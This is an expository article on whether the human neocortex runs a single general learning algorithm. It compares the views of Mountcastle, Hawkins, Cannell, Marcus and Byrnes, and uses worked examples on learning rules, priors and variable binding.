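# Is There a Universal Learning Architecture in the Human Brain, and What Would Machine Learning Need From It?

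## What a learning architecture is, and what "universal" could mean

The neocortex, or cortex for short, is the folded outer sheet of the mammalian brain. In humans it is two to four millimetres thick and makes up about three quarters of the brain. Different areas of it handle sight, hearing, speech and planning, yet they look much alike under a microscope, with the same six layers of cells almost everywhere. Neuroscientists have long asked how one kind of tissue comes to do such different work. One proposal is that the brain has a universal learning architecture, a single general system for learning that repeats across the cortex and is adapted to different uses by experience. This also interests people who build AI, because a design that worked for sight, speech and planning would be worth copying.

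A learning architecture is the fixed part of a system that learns. It consists of the components, their wiring, the rule that changes the connections between them, and the signals that measure how well the system is doing. What the system learns is not part of the architecture.

### The parts of the brain

Anatomists number the six layers of the cortex from the outside in. Layer IV receives most of the signals from outside the cortex. Cells in layers II and III send signals to other parts of the cortex, and cells in layers V and VI often send signals out of the cortex.

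A cortical area is a patch of cortex with its own connections and typical function, such as the primary visual area at the back of the head. Glasser and colleagues drew a widely cited map of these areas in 2016. According to *A Comparison of two Maps of the Human Neocortex*, they averaged the brain scans of 210 healthy young adults and put a border wherever the thickness of the cortex, the insulation of its nerve fibres, its connections or its responses changed sharply. They counted 180 areas in each hemisphere, 97 of them new. Two other groups using different kinds of data also arrived at about 180, according to *A new 3D myeloarchitectonic map of the human neocortex*.

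The cortex works together with several other structures:

- The thalamus, deep in the middle of the brain, relays signals from the senses to the cortex and from one cortical area to another. The cortex sends fibres back to it, and the neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly (2026), in *This is how the Neocortex Learns*, argues that this loop is what teaches the cortex to predict.
- The basal ganglia are clusters of cells around the thalamus. They start and coordinate movements, according to NINDS's *Brain Basics*, a primer from the US National Institute of Neurological Disorders and Stroke, and Parkinson's disease attacks them. Their largest part is the striatum.
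- The hippocampus stores particular events quickly, whereas the cortex picks up regularities slowly, over many experiences.
- The cerebellum, below the cortex at the back of the head, coordinates movement and seems to contribute to language and thought. It has about a tenth of the brain's volume and more than half of its neurons.
- The hypothalamus, which *Brain Basics* compares to a pearl in size, helps to govern waking, stress, appetite and emotion.
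- The brainstem joins the brain to the spinal cord and has its own circuits for sight and movement. In mice, one such circuit detects an approaching bird and connects directly to another that makes the animal run, as the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026) points out in *"Learning from scratch" in the brain*.

### Weights, errors and backpropagation

An artificial neural network is a program built from many simple units, loosely modelled on neurons. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a connection weight, adds up the results and passes on the total, usually after a simple transformation. The weight is analogous to the strength of a synapse, the junction between two neurons. A large network may have billions of weights, and nearly everything it has learned is stored in their values.

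Engineers train a network by measuring the error in its output and changing the weights to reduce it. The usual method is gradient descent, in which the training program works out whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the error, then moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers it.

The hard part is working out how much each weight contributed to the error, which researchers call the credit assignment problem. Suppose an input of 1 passes through a weight of 1 and then a weight of 3, giving an output of 3 when the right answer is 2. Raising the later weight by 0.01 raises the output by 0.01, but raising the earlier weight by the same amount raises it by 0.03, because the later weight triples the change. So the earlier weight has three times as much influence on the error. Backpropagation computes these influences by starting from the error at the output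 and working backwards, multiplying by each weight it crosses. One backward sweep gives the influence of every weight in the network. Neuroscientists dispute whether living neurons could do anything equivalent, since a synapse has no obvious way of detecting the strength of connections further along.

### One rule, two functions

A network with a single weight is enough to show how one learning rule can produce different abilities. The unit multiplies its input by the weight, which starts at 0. At every step the rule moves the weight by half the error:

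new weight = old weight + 0.5 × (target − old weight × input) × input

Let the input be 1 throughout. If the target is 2, the first error is 2 and the weight moves to 1. The next error is 1, so the weight moves to 1.5, then 1.75, and so on towards 2. If the target is −1, the same rule moves the weight to −0.5, then −0.75, and so on towards −1. After training, the unit with target 2 doubles any number it receives, and the unit with target −1 reverses its sign, so an input of 5 gives very nearly 10 from one and −5 from the other. The rule specifies neither doubling nor sign reversal, and the difference between the units comes from the training signal.

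The example also has parts that were not learned. Someone chose one unit with one input, a starting weight of 0, a step of half the error, and a source of targets. With a step of a tenth of the error, the weight would reach the same value more slowly. With a step of more than twice the error, each correction would overshoot so far that the errors grew. No amount of training will make the unit output 1 for an input of 0, because zero times any weight is zero. Limits like this, which a learner has before it sees any data, are part of its prior.

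Byrnes makes the same distinction for the brain. He says a part of the brain learns from scratch if its output is useless to the animal at first and becomes useful only through learning within the animal's life. The genes may still fix the learning rule, the large-scale wiring, how signals turn into outputs, and settings such as how fast each region learns. By this definition, the cortex could contain 50,000 different learning algorithms and still learn from scratch, though Byrnes does not believe it contains that many. The feedback that guides learning can also come from within the brain. He imagines a bird born with a brainstem that can recognize a good song but not produce one. The bird learns to sing by trial and error, yet the song is still innate in the ordinary sense.

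### Three meanings of "universal"

Writers on this subject use "universal" for three different claims. One is cortical uniformity, the idea that every part of the cortex runs roughly the same algorithm, which goes back to the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle. Byrnes, who accepts it, says that a researcher who really understood one area would be well on the way to understanding all the others. He compares the cortex to the transformer, the network design that underlies today's large language models and that engineers also train to produce images, music and commands for robots.

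A second claim is that the brain is the same from person to person. The evidence for this is strong, at least on a coarse scale. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (Jacob Cannell, 2015) observes that since the anatomist Korbinian Brodmann mapped the cortex a century ago, researchers have kept finding the same areas in the same places doing the same jobs. This regularity does not settle whether the brain is a general learner, as Cannell argues, or whether evolution designed each area for its task. Cannell concedes that it seems to favour the second view, but if genes wire the eyes to the same patch of cortex in everyone, a general learner would also turn that patch into visual cortex in everyone.

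The most ambitious claim is that the brain could in principle learn anything learnable. It came up in a public argument in December 2025, which The Decoder reported in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, said that human intelligence is highly specialised and only looks general to humans. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but said that the architecture of a general system can learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He considered brains approximate examples of such systems.

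Taken literally, that is too strong. The no-free-lunch theorems show why every learner needs a prior. Suppose a learner has seen the digits 0, 1, 0, 1 and must guess the next one. If 0 and 1 are equally likely to follow, the rule "continue the pattern" does exactly as well as the rule "break the pattern". Continuing the pattern works better only in a world where patterns tend to continue. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) concludes that any claim to general learning presupposes some range of tasks, stated or not. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) adds that a learner also needs a bias about which biases to adopt, and that neither experience nor evolution can supply that bias.

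*Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) presents a sharper argument from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computer program that reads a sequence of 0s and 1s and gives a probability for each possible next digit, we can write a second program that repeatedly runs the first on the digits printed so far, finds a digit to which it gives a probability of one half or less, and prints that digit. The printed sequence is computable because a program produces it, but the first program never gives the true next digit a probability above one half, however much of the sequence it has seen. So no computable learner can learn every computable pattern. A weighted mixture of all computable predictors would avoid this problem, but no computer can run that mixture.

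This matters for Hassabis's wording, because a universal computer can run any program it is given but can't necessarily discover every program from data. The argument has little bearing on ordinary learning, however, because the unlearnable sequence depends on the learner's own workings, and there is no reason to expect the natural world to produce such a sequence. In practice, neural networks do carry over from one real problem to another, and *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) describes what they learn as relatively universal compared with what other kinds of model learn. The defensible version of the claim is that the brain can learn a very wide range of the things in its world, though how wide is an empirical question.

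None of the three claims implies either of the others. A sheet of a million copies of the one-weight unit would be uniform, but it could learn only to multiply by a constant. Two people might each have a uniform cortex that ran a different algorithm. Nearly everyone has a heart, a liver and kidneys in the same places, yet the three organs differ from one another, and the knee-jerk reflex is common to nearly all people without being a general learner. A computer can run any program that fits in its memory, although its processor and memory chips are completely different, and a computer with another design can run the same programs. Evidence that brains are alike across people, or that people can learn almost anything, is therefore not yet evidence that the cortex is uniform.

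### Marr's three levels

The word "same" causes as much trouble as "universal". The neuroscientist David Marr argued in *Vision* (1982) that understanding an information-processing device requires understanding it at three levels. His example was a supermarket cash register.

The top level concerns what the device computes and why. A cash register adds rather than multiplies because of what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods should not matter, paying for two piles separately should cost the same as paying for them together, and returning an item should cancel its price. Marr notes that these conditions together define addition. The middle level concerns how the device represents its inputs and outputs, and what algorithm it uses to turn one into the other. The register might use decimal digits and carry from right to left, or it might use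 binary. The bottom level concerns the physical machinery. A child adding on paper may follow the same algorithm as the register with quite different hardware.

Marr held that the levels constrain one another only loosely. He and Tomaso Poggio had proposed two successive algorithms for judging depth with two eyes, both based on the same theory of what the eyes must compute. He also urged extreme caution in drawing conclusions about algorithms from recordings of neurons.

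Whether the two one-weight units are "the same" depends on the level. At the top level they differ, since one doubles its input and the other reverses its sign. At the middle level they share a learning rule. At the bottom level, one might be a transistor circuit and the other a living synapse. The same applies to the cortex, where uniformity is mainly a claim about the middle level. Much of the evidence for it, such as the repeated six layers, comes from the bottom level, and much of the evidence against it, the fact that areas do different things, comes from the top, so neither kind settles the question alone.

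Even writers who use Marr's scheme differ on what belongs at each level. O'Reilly sets three requirements for any theory of cortical learning: it must approximate a powerful general-purpose algorithm, known brain circuits must be able to carry it out, and the chemistry of synapses must be able to support it. He matches these to Marr's three levels and argues that only backpropagation, or something close to it, meets the requirement at the top level. But backpropagation is a procedure, so in Marr's own terms it would fit more naturally at the middle level. Two researchers can therefore agree that the cortex learns by reducing its errors and still disagree about whether it runs one algorithm.

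The dispute has three main positions. Cannell and other proponents of a universal learner hold that the whole cortex runs one general learning algorithm, and that people learn nearly all of their mental abilities with it. Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides and John Tooby hold that the mind is a collection of specialised circuits, each evolved to solve a particular problem that human ancestors faced. Byrnes holds that the cortex is a general learner that starts out useless, and that the hypothalamus and brainstem train it towards many inborn goals.

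## The view that one general algorithm fills the whole cortex

### Mountcastle's proposal

In the 1950s Vernon Mountcastle, a neurophysiologist at Johns Hopkins University, found that the cells in a small vertical plug of cortex all respond to the same patch of skin, while the cells in the next plug respond to a different patch. Neuroscientists call such a plug a cortical column. In 1978 he argued in an essay that columns do the same kind of work throughout the cortex. In the main passage, reprinted in Information Philosopher's *Vernon Mountcastle*, he writes that what they do is "qualitatively similar in all neocortical regions" and that there is "nothing intrinsically motor about the motor cortex".

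In *A Thousand Brains* (2021), Jeff Hawkins, a Silicon Valley engineer who has spent decades developing Mountcastle's idea, retells Mountcastle's account of how the cortex grew. Much of the brain grew as evolution added new parts on top of old ones, but the cortex grew by copying one basic circuit, so it spread in area without getting much thicker. Hawkins estimates that a human cortex has about 150,000 columns, each covering about a square millimetre. What an area does depends on its connections. A patch that receives signals from the eyes becomes visual, and patches that receive signals from other patches take on language and planning.

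Mountcastle did not say what a column does. Kawakami (2025), in *Finding Similar Objects and Active Inference for Surprise in Numenta Neocortex Model*, notes that Mountcastle proposed no algorithm. According to Information Philosopher, even the word "algorithm" is Hawkins's, since Mountcastle wrote only of a similar processing function. Hawkins compares him with Darwin, who knew how evolution worked but not where in the body to find the mechanism, whereas Mountcastle knew where to look but not what the mechanism was.

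This leaves open what is the same across areas. In *A lightly-edited email conversation between Adam Marblestone and Holden Karnofsky* (2016), Marblestone, then a neuroscientist at MIT, distinguishes three possibilities. All areas might run a common computation, meaning that they process their signals in the same way from moment to moment. They might have only a common learning rule, which could produce a different computation in each area. Or they might share only a way of exchanging signals and be quite specialised inside. Marblestone considers the first the least plausible and the third the most plausible. Hawkins argues for a common computation, though Marblestone thinks he mixes it with a common learning rule. Cannell's universal learner needs only a common learning rule.

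### The memory-prediction framework

Hawkins's first theory began when he was a graduate student at Berkeley. At his desk, he realised that he would notice if his pencil cup moved from the right side to the left, or if his stapler changed length, even if he was not thinking about either. The only explanation he could find was that his cortex constantly predicted what he was about to see, hear and feel. He published the theory in *On Intelligence* (2004) as the memory-prediction framework.

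In this theory, the areas of the cortex form a hierarchy, and each area stores the sequences it often receives. When someone hears a familiar song, a low area matches the notes to a stored phrase and sends up one signal for the whole phrase. A higher area stores the order of the phrases, so it can predict the next one and send that prediction back down, which prepares the low area for particular notes. If a wrong note arrives, the low area sends up the details, and the higher area switches to another interpretation. Hawkins argued that the same procedure would work for sight or language, because objects consist of smaller objects just as songs consist of phrases. *How uniform is the neocortex?* quotes a passage from *On Intelligence* that gives the example of a house, which has rooms, which have windows, which have latches.

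Predictive coding is a closely related theory, in which each level of the cortex compares predictions from above with signals from below and corrects itself where they differ. *How uniform is the neocortex?* favours predictive coding as the common algorithm, but leaves open how much physiological evidence supports it.

The memory-prediction framework lacked detail. It explained how a column could predict the next note, but a person's own movements also change what the senses receive. When a finger slides down the side of a mug, what it feels next depends on where it is on the mug and which way it is moving. Hawkins says that in 2016 he and his team realised that every column must keep track of a location.

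### The Thousand Brains theory

The Thousand Brains theory followed. In a 2017 paper on columns in the neocortex, Hawkins, Ahmad and Cui proposed that each column learns complete models of objects, even though it senses only a small patch at a time. It does this by recording what it senses at each location in a reference frame, a system of coordinates fixed to the object, like the grid lines on a map. Grid cells, in an older part of the brain next to the hippocampus, track an animal's location in its surroundings. In *A Framework for Intelligence and Cortical Function Based on Grid Cells*, Hawkins, Lewis and colleagues (2019) suggested that similar cells in every column might track the location of a fingertip or a patch of the retina on an object.

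*The Thousand Brains Theory 2.0* (Hawkins, Leadholm and Clay, 2025, revised August 2026) assigns the steps to particular layers. A sensed feature, such as an edge, arrives in layer IV. Cells in the upper part of layer VI represent the sensor's location on the object, and two-way connections link the feature to the location. When the sensor moves, a movement signal shifts the location, and the new location triggers a prediction of the feature stored there. Cells in layer III combine many of these feature-location pairs and represent the whole object, so their activity stays steady while activity in the other two layers changes with every movement.

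Recognition works by elimination. Goria (2026), in *Reference frames are the static limit of a dynamical representation*, describes how Monty, the software that implements the theory, does this. Each software column, or learning module, keeps a list of hypotheses. A hypothesis consists of an object, its orientation, and the sensor's location on it. After every movement the module updates each hypothesis in two steps:

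new location = old location + movement, rotated to fit the object's supposed orientation

new evidence = *a* × old evidence + *b* × (match of features + match of orientation)

Here *a* and *b* are fixed weights. Suppose both are 1, and the two matches sum to 1 for a good fit and −1 for a bad one. A module has learned three objects: a mug with its handle on the right, a glass and a bowl. The fingertip first touches a curved rim, which fits all three, so each scores 1. It moves down and feels a straight wall, which fits the mug and the glass but not the bowl, so the scores are 2, 2 and 0. Then it moves right and hits a handle, and the scores are 3, 1 and −1. Monty deletes hypotheses that stop gaining evidence. If even the best one stalls, it adds new ones, because the correct object may not be among the current ones.

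Many columns usually sense the same object at once, and Hawkins proposes that they reach agreement by what he calls voting. Suppose one fingertip feels a rim, which could belong to a mug, a glass or a bowl, while another feels a handle, which could belong to a mug, a jug or a pan. Only a mug fits both. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that the brain combines this information through long-range connections between the layer III cells of different columns. Connections between cells that are active together strengthen during learning, so activity representing a mug in one column makes the same representation more likely in the others. In Monty, each module also corrects incoming votes for the distance between the two sensors. A single column may need several movements to recognise an object, but a group can often do it in one grasp or glance.

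Voting would also explain some connections that make little sense in a strict hierarchy, such as the direct ones between the first areas to receive touch, sound and sight. If those areas represented only edges and tones, the connections would carry little useful information, since an edge under the finger does not predict any particular tone. But if they all represent whole objects, the connections can be used to compare which object each area has identified.

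The 2025 paper proposes roles for two other parts of the system. One is the thalamus, which passes sensory signals to the cortex. Someone who tilts their head by 20 degrees can still read, although the letters now fall on the retina at an angle. Hawkins and colleagues propose that cells in the thalamus rotate the signals back by passing on one of several inputs, with layer VI controlling which one. They cite recordings from monkeys in a tilting chair, in which some neurons in the primary visual cortex kept responding to the same edge however far the chair tilted. These recordings show that the brain corrects for tilt early in visual processing, but not that the thalamus does it.

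The other is the hierarchy. Hawkins and colleagues hold that every area learns whole objects, whereas in the usual view low areas detect simple features and only high areas recognise objects. They hold that the hierarchy links parts to wholes, such as a wheel to a bicycle. *Object Behaviors*, part of the Thousand Brains Project's documentation, adds to each column a second reference frame that stores how an object changes over time.

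*Thousand-Brains Systems* (Leadholm, Clay and colleagues, 2025) states that the theory covers all objects, from things held in the hand to abstract concepts of society and mathematics. This claim is much less secure than the account of touch and sight. A finger moving over a mug is clearly moving through a space, but it is unclear what the coordinates of a concept such as justice would be, or what moving through them would involve. Even for physical objects, the location cells in layer VI remain a prediction.

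### Cannell's universal learning machine

Cannell's version says less about columns and more about the brain as a whole. He defines a universal learning machine by what it has before any experience:

- a prior over models, meaning a starting judgment of which of the possible internal programs are likely to be useful;
- an initial utility function, which measures how good an outcome is;
- a general learning algorithm, which uses experience to find better programs.

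The one-weight unit of the previous section has crude versions of all three, but it can only multiply by a constant. Cannell's machine can in principle learn any program, and it also uses its learning algorithm to improve how it learns. In his view, the human brain starts with this machinery, a rough architecture, and a small library of simple inborn circuits, and learns the rest.

He then matches the definition to the brain. The cortex consists of general-purpose modules, each a sheet of neurons that can be trained for many tasks. The utility function is in the amygdala, a cluster of cells involved in emotion, and in the reward circuits connected to it. Infants start with basic taste detectors and simple likes and dislikes. Feedback from digestion and general health refines these over the years, which is how adults come to enjoy coffee or beer.

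Something must still coordinate the cortical areas. Reading a word aloud requires signals to pass from visual areas to language areas and then to areas that control the mouth, while other tasks need other routes. Cannell proposes that the basal ganglia, known mainly for their role in choosing movements, do this coordinating. He reasons that a system that can choose between movements can also choose between subgoals, or between routes for a signal.

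In Cannell's simplified model, *N* modules have *N*² possible connections, counting each module's connection to itself. A control network receives a compressed summary of what all the modules are doing and sets a gate on each connection. The gate is a number that multiplies the signal, so a gate of 1 lets the signal through unchanged and a gate of 0 blocks it. By opening and closing gates in sequence, the brain could run a mental program step by step. If the control network had one input and one output for every possible connection, and wired each input to each output, it would need *N*⁴ connections of its own, or 100 million for 100 modules, so Cannell expects the real wiring to be much sparser. He is also unsure whether the basal ganglia control every pair of modules or make simpler choices, such as which module to take input from.

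Cannell contrasts his hypothesis with evolved modularity, the view of evolutionary psychologists such as Cosmides and Tooby. He says that finding structures and wiring in the brain that directly implement a universal learning machine would support his view. He also counts as support experiments in which an area takes on a new job when its input changes, such as the rewiring of newborn ferrets, and he considers these decisive for the cortex. He argues that a brain's failure to learn something does not refute his view, just as an old Intel 486 chip is still a general-purpose computer even if some calculations would take it longer than a human lifetime. He also argues that human biases do not refute it, for reasons given in his answer to an objection below.

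With both of these ruled out, the hypothesis is hard to refute by watching what people can and cannot do, so it has to be tested inside the brain. If researchers found areas with elaborate circuits that were ready for one task before any relevant experience, and that kept doing that task when given different input, Cannell's claim would be wrong for those areas.

### The argument for one algorithm

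Hawkins and Cannell disagree about much of the detail, but their arguments overlap enough to combine into one:

1. The tissue of the cortex looks much the same in every area.
2. The human cortex expanded within a few million years. That is probably too short for evolution to develop many complex new circuits, but long enough to copy an existing one many times.
3. People learn to read, write computer programs and do physics, although evolution never selected for these abilities.
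4. In machines, a few simple learning methods have mastered very different tasks.

So the cortex probably runs one general algorithm.

Hawkins defends the argument from similar tissue by saying that if two computer chips had nearly identical circuits, it would be safe to assume that they did nearly the same thing. That works for chips with a fixed job, but two identical processors can run different programs. Similar tissue is therefore better evidence for a common learning rule than for a common computation. The strength of this evidence also depends on how detailed the maps of the tissue are. Marblestone pointed out in 2016 that nobody had yet mapped the cortex connection by connection across several areas, and that evolution has many ways to adjust a circuit that would not show up at a coarser scale.

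The argument from rapid expansion is weaker than it seems. A few million years is more than 100,000 human generations, and it is hard to say how many new circuits evolution could produce in that time. Copied areas can also diverge. Marblestone's example is the hand and the foot, which grow from related genetic programs that have diverged in useful ways. He suspects that the cortex is similar, with areas perhaps differing in what they learn to optimise. Rapid expansion also concerns only what humans added since their early ancestors, so it is not evidence about whether the areas were alike in the first place. But it does make it less likely that every distinctively human ability has its own complex circuit.

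Hawkins finds the argument from new abilities the most compelling. It rules out a mind made only of circuits limited to their ancestral tasks, since writing is only a few thousand years old and programming is younger. But people might also learn new skills by combining different circuits. For example, a reader could use one system for recognising shapes and another for understanding speech. Marblestone thinks the brain may have 20 or 30 basic algorithms, which would be enough to explain why people can learn physics.

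Machine learning has changed the debate most. *How uniform is the neocortex?* describes an earlier expectation that recognising images, producing speech and playing Go would each need a different and perhaps very complicated method. Neural networks trained by gradient descent then did all three at or above human level. Go was the biggest surprise, because judging a position seems to require strategy rather than perception. Without looking ahead, AlphaGo Zero's network scored 3,055 on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. The earlier version that beat the European champion 5–0 scored 3,144 with lookahead. The spread of the transformer has since strengthened the case for one general algorithm.

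This shows that one general method can be enough for very different tasks, which makes it more plausible that the brain uses one but does not show that it does. Genes could still have given the cortex a separate built-in response to each kind of input. *How uniform is the neocortex?* grants this with a comparison to stem cells, which start out alike and then specialise according to their surroundings. The evidence from machines also supports Cannell's view more than Hawkins's, because the successful systems learn by backpropagation and have no built-in reference frames. Leadholm and colleagues argue that backpropagation does not fit the known biology and that these systems are weaker for lacking structured models.

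### Biases, and what a brain can learn in practice

Many readers of Cannell's essay object that people do not behave like universal learners. They jump to conclusions and misjudge risks, and mathematicians worked out the rules of probability only a few centuries ago. Cannell replies that a universal learner is only as rational as its experience and learning machinery allow. He attributes biases to a lack of time, energy or motivation to learn better methods. He therefore thinks education matters more than inborn flaws, though he accepts that some inborn limits may exist.

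Cannell's reply is reasonable, since a system trained by rewards will learn whatever has been rewarded, including quick guesses that are usually good enough. But it needs testing. If it is right, a bias should shrink with enough practice and good feedback, and should vary between people with different educations. A bias that survived long training in nearly everyone would be better explained by something built in.

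The other objection is that being able to learn something in principle is weak evidence that a person will learn it. A learner that tried every program 100 binary digits long, at a billion programs a second, would need about 40 trillion years to try them all. It would eventually find the right program, but too late to help an animal. Cannell agrees that practical learners need good priors, but he thinks the success of deep learning shows that a small prior is enough.

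Deep learning systems, however, make up for their small priors with a lot of data. Leadholm and colleagues note that language models train on orders of magnitude more language than any child hears. So either the brain learns much more efficiently than these systems do, or it starts with much more knowledge than Cannell allows.

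## The view that the cortex is a collection of different specialised circuits

*The atoms of neural computation* (2014) was written by Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, Tom Dean of Google, and Marblestone, the neuroscientist who later doubted that all areas run a common computation. They asked whether the search for a single repeated cortical circuit was misguided, since after nearly four decades neuroscientists still did not agree on what that circuit was or whether it existed. They proposed that the cortex contains many kinds of circuit, each performing one basic operation, and that the brain combines these operations to see, speak and plan.

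### A shared template with different wiring

Any such theory has to explain why areas that work differently look so similar. The article's companion document, *Frequently Asked Questions for: The Atoms of Neural Computation* (2014), suggests that areas may have the same types of cell in the same layers, with branches spread in the same way, but differ in the connections between those cells. Molecules in the cells would control which neighbours form synapses, a step that Marcus and colleagues call the "last mile" of wiring. The differences would be visible only if someone traced individual connections. For example, a layer V cell with one molecular tag might form synapses only with cells that carry a matching molecule, while a layer V cell with another tag might strengthen its connections to whichever neighbours were active at the same time.

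In a talk earlier that year, *Computational diversity and the mesoscale organization of the neocortex*, Marcus compared the cortex to a field-programmable gate array, a chip with a grid of near-identical blocks. An engineer can configure one block to add numbers and another to check whether two signals are both on. Marcus had once expected Broca's area, a region of the frontal lobe involved in speech, to have a custom-built circuit, but he dropped the idea because the anatomy did not support it. He came to expect cortical areas to be related somewhat as a wing and an arm are, following the same plan but differing in kind as well as in size.

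Evolution often produces such families by duplication and divergence. Most changes to an important gene do harm if an animal has only one copy, but if it has two, one can keep doing the old job while the other changes. Marcus's favourite example is colour vision. An eye with one type of light receptor cannot separate colour from brightness, but once a second copy of the receptor responds to different wavelengths, the brain can compare their signals. He thinks cortical circuits diverged in a similar way.

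Marcus admitted that this was a framework with few firm predictions. The main prediction is that areas will differ in their detailed synaptic connections, which nobody could check in 2014. He and his colleagues listed known differences in anatomy and gene activity between areas. These differences make the idea plausible but do not show that the areas compute different things. They also doubted that the rewiring experiments would work outside the sensory areas.

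### The ten computations

The companion document has a table of ten computations that such circuits might perform. Marcus and colleagues present it as a preliminary guess, and they care more about compiling a catalogue than about any one entry.

Three of the computations concern perception. In rapid classification, such as recognising a face at a glance, cells that detect an edge in one place feed cells that respond to the edge anywhere nearby. Several such stages make recognition less dependent on exact position. To recognise patterns over time, such as spoken words, the cortex combines signals from the senses with expectations from higher areas. Efficient coding represents each input with a few active cells out of many.

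The table lists working memory and decision making under the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. Working memory keeps information available after its source has gone, perhaps through loops of neurons that keep one another active. In decision making, neurons that represent different options might inhibit one another until one option wins. The basal ganglia might also use rewards to learn which action to select.

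Routing and gain control regulate signals in many areas. Routing determines which signals reach which area, for example when someone follows one voice at a noisy party. Gain control adjusts the strength of responses. In these theories, it usually does so by dividing each cell's response by the activity of a group of cells. Suppose three cells respond to parts of a scene with strengths 10, 30 and 60. If the light doubles, the responses become 20, 60 and 120. Dividing by the total gives 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 both times, so the pattern no longer depends on the lighting.

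The other three are sequencing, the representation of variables, and variable binding. Sequencing puts events in order, possibly through chains in which each group of neurons triggers the next. Representing a variable means encoding a quantity, such as the direction of an arm movement, so that other circuits can transform it. Many cells can do this together if each responds most strongly to a different direction. Marcus considers variable binding the hardest to explain by pattern recognition.

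### Why pattern recognition seemed insufficient

Variable binding links a variable, such as *x* in algebra or the subject of a sentence, to whatever currently fills it. "Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" contain the same words, so a system that registers only which words are present cannot tell them apart. To distinguish them, a system has to record who is chasing whom, and do so for any noun, including one it has just learned.

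Marcus's doubts came from testing neural networks on one of the simplest rules with a variable, that the output equals the input. He trained them only on even numbers written in binary, which always end in 0. A person who sees that 2 gives 2, 4 gives 4 and 8 gives 8 will expect 7 to give 7, but the networks failed on odd numbers.

The reason is the learning rule for the one-weight unit, which changes a weight in proportion to the input it carries. The last input digit was 0 throughout training, so the weights leading from it never changed, and the unit producing the last output digit learned only to output 0. Learning to copy the other digits did not help, because each output digit has its own weights. Marcus found that adding more layers between input and output did not help either.

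Infants do better at this. Marcus's experiments showed that seven-month-olds can make a version of this inference, and later work found that newborns can extend such a rule to elements they have never encountered. Marcus also pointed to a network by Geoffrey Hinton that learned the relations in one family tree but had great difficulty transferring them to another.

At the talk, a listener objected that a universal computer can carry out any function, so the brain's many abilities do not require many kinds of circuit. Marcus replied that a network may be able to represent a function but not learn it from examples. He added that a laptop is universal too, but nobody could usefully explain its software without describing its instructions and subroutines.

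### Proposed circuits for variable binding

In one proposal, the prefrontal cortex stores pointers. Suppose one patch holds "dogs" and another holds "cats". A third patch, for the subject of the sentence, holds only the location of the word to use. Signals from this patch cause the basal ganglia to open a gate at that location, which releases the word. The rule "report whatever is at the subject's location" works for any word because it does not depend on which word is there. O'Reilly and colleagues built a network of this kind in 2013, and it solved rule-learning problems that conventional networks could not. Marcus took this as support for his view because the network's designers had built in variables and operations on them.

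Another proposal uses multiplication. Patterns of neural activity represent both words and roles, and we can write each pattern as a list of numbers. For example, the subject role could be (1, 0), the object role (0, 1), "dogs" (2, 1) and "cats" (4, 3). We multiply every number in a word by every number in its role, which produces a grid. For "dogs" as subject, the rows of the grid are (2, 0) and (1, 0), and for "cats" as object they are (0, 4) and (0, 3). Adding the two grids gives the rows (2, 4) and (1, 3), whereas adding the two words without their roles gives (6, 4) whichever animal does the chasing.

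Multiplying this grid by the subject role gives its first column, (2, 1), which represents "dogs". For "cats chase dogs" the columns swap, so the same step gives "cats". One set of connections therefore handles every word in every role. Marcus and colleagues say it is not yet clear whether the brain has the precise connections this method needs.

A third idea relies on timing. Neurons for "subject" and "dogs" would fire together, while neurons for "object" and "cats" would fire together at a different point in the cycle. Marcus and colleagues called for experiments that could distinguish between such proposals.

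### Innate faculties and neural reuse

These building blocks differ from the modules of Cosmides, Tooby and the psychologist Steven Pinker, which are evolved mental faculties for particular subject matter, such as recognising faces or detecting people who cheat in an exchange. A building block is an operation that is not tied to any subject matter. Variable binding, for example, could serve grammar, algebra and reasoning about relatives. Marcus compares the blocks to a microprocessor's instructions, which one has to understand before one can understand a program such as Microsoft Word. One can accept a range of basic operations without accepting innate faculties, although Marcus suggests that genes may prepare Broca's area for the tree-like structure of sentences.

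Anderson and Finlay (2014), in *Allocating structure to function*, argue against dedicated modules and for neural reuse, in which one part of the brain serves many functions. Researchers have looked for specialised circuits, such as a single neuron in the frog's brain that would detect a croak by its two main frequencies, but found that many features of adaptive behaviour have none. Even in the tiny worm *C. elegans*, neurons and behaviours are only loosely matched. A well-fed worm relies almost entirely on one type of sensory neuron to avoid the odour octanol, but after an hour of starvation it relies on three.

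Reuse counts against assigning each faculty to its own area. It is compatible with Marcus and colleagues' building blocks, which they intended to be reusable. But it makes their table harder to complete, because what an area does may change with circumstances.

### Byrnes's reply

In 2020 Byrnes tried to derive all ten computations in the table from one algorithm. In his scheme the cortex builds many small generative models, each of which predicts, with some confidence, that other models or incoming signals will be on or off. Compatible models can combine, so the models for "purple" and "jar" can form a model for "purple jar". The cortex favours models that predict well and lead to good outcomes. Byrnes allowed that different areas could have different settings and that genes could specify a rough wiring plan.

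| Computation | Byrnes's account | How far it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid classification | Fast pathways suggest likely models and slower ones refine the choice | Partly explained |
| Patterns over time | Models exchange probabilities, so context can identify a smudged letter | Explained |
| Efficient coding | Hawkins's method re-encodes the signals on every forward connection | Explained by adding a component |
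| Working memory | Active models fade gradually | Asserted |
| Decision making | The basal ganglia boost patterns that predict reward, and contradictory models suppress each other | Explained |
| Routing | Active models send their predictions to the right places | Asserted |
| Gain control | He assumes that it is part of the algorithm | Asserted |
| Sequencing | Models include the order of events | Explained in outline |
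| Representing variables | Coding by many cells "fits right in" | Asserted |
| Variable binding | Models of words and grammar combine into a sentence | Sketched for one sentence |

The reply is most convincing for perception, sequences and choice, which depend heavily on prediction. It is weaker on working memory, since gradual fading does not explain how someone remembers a phone number until they have dialled it and then forgets it.

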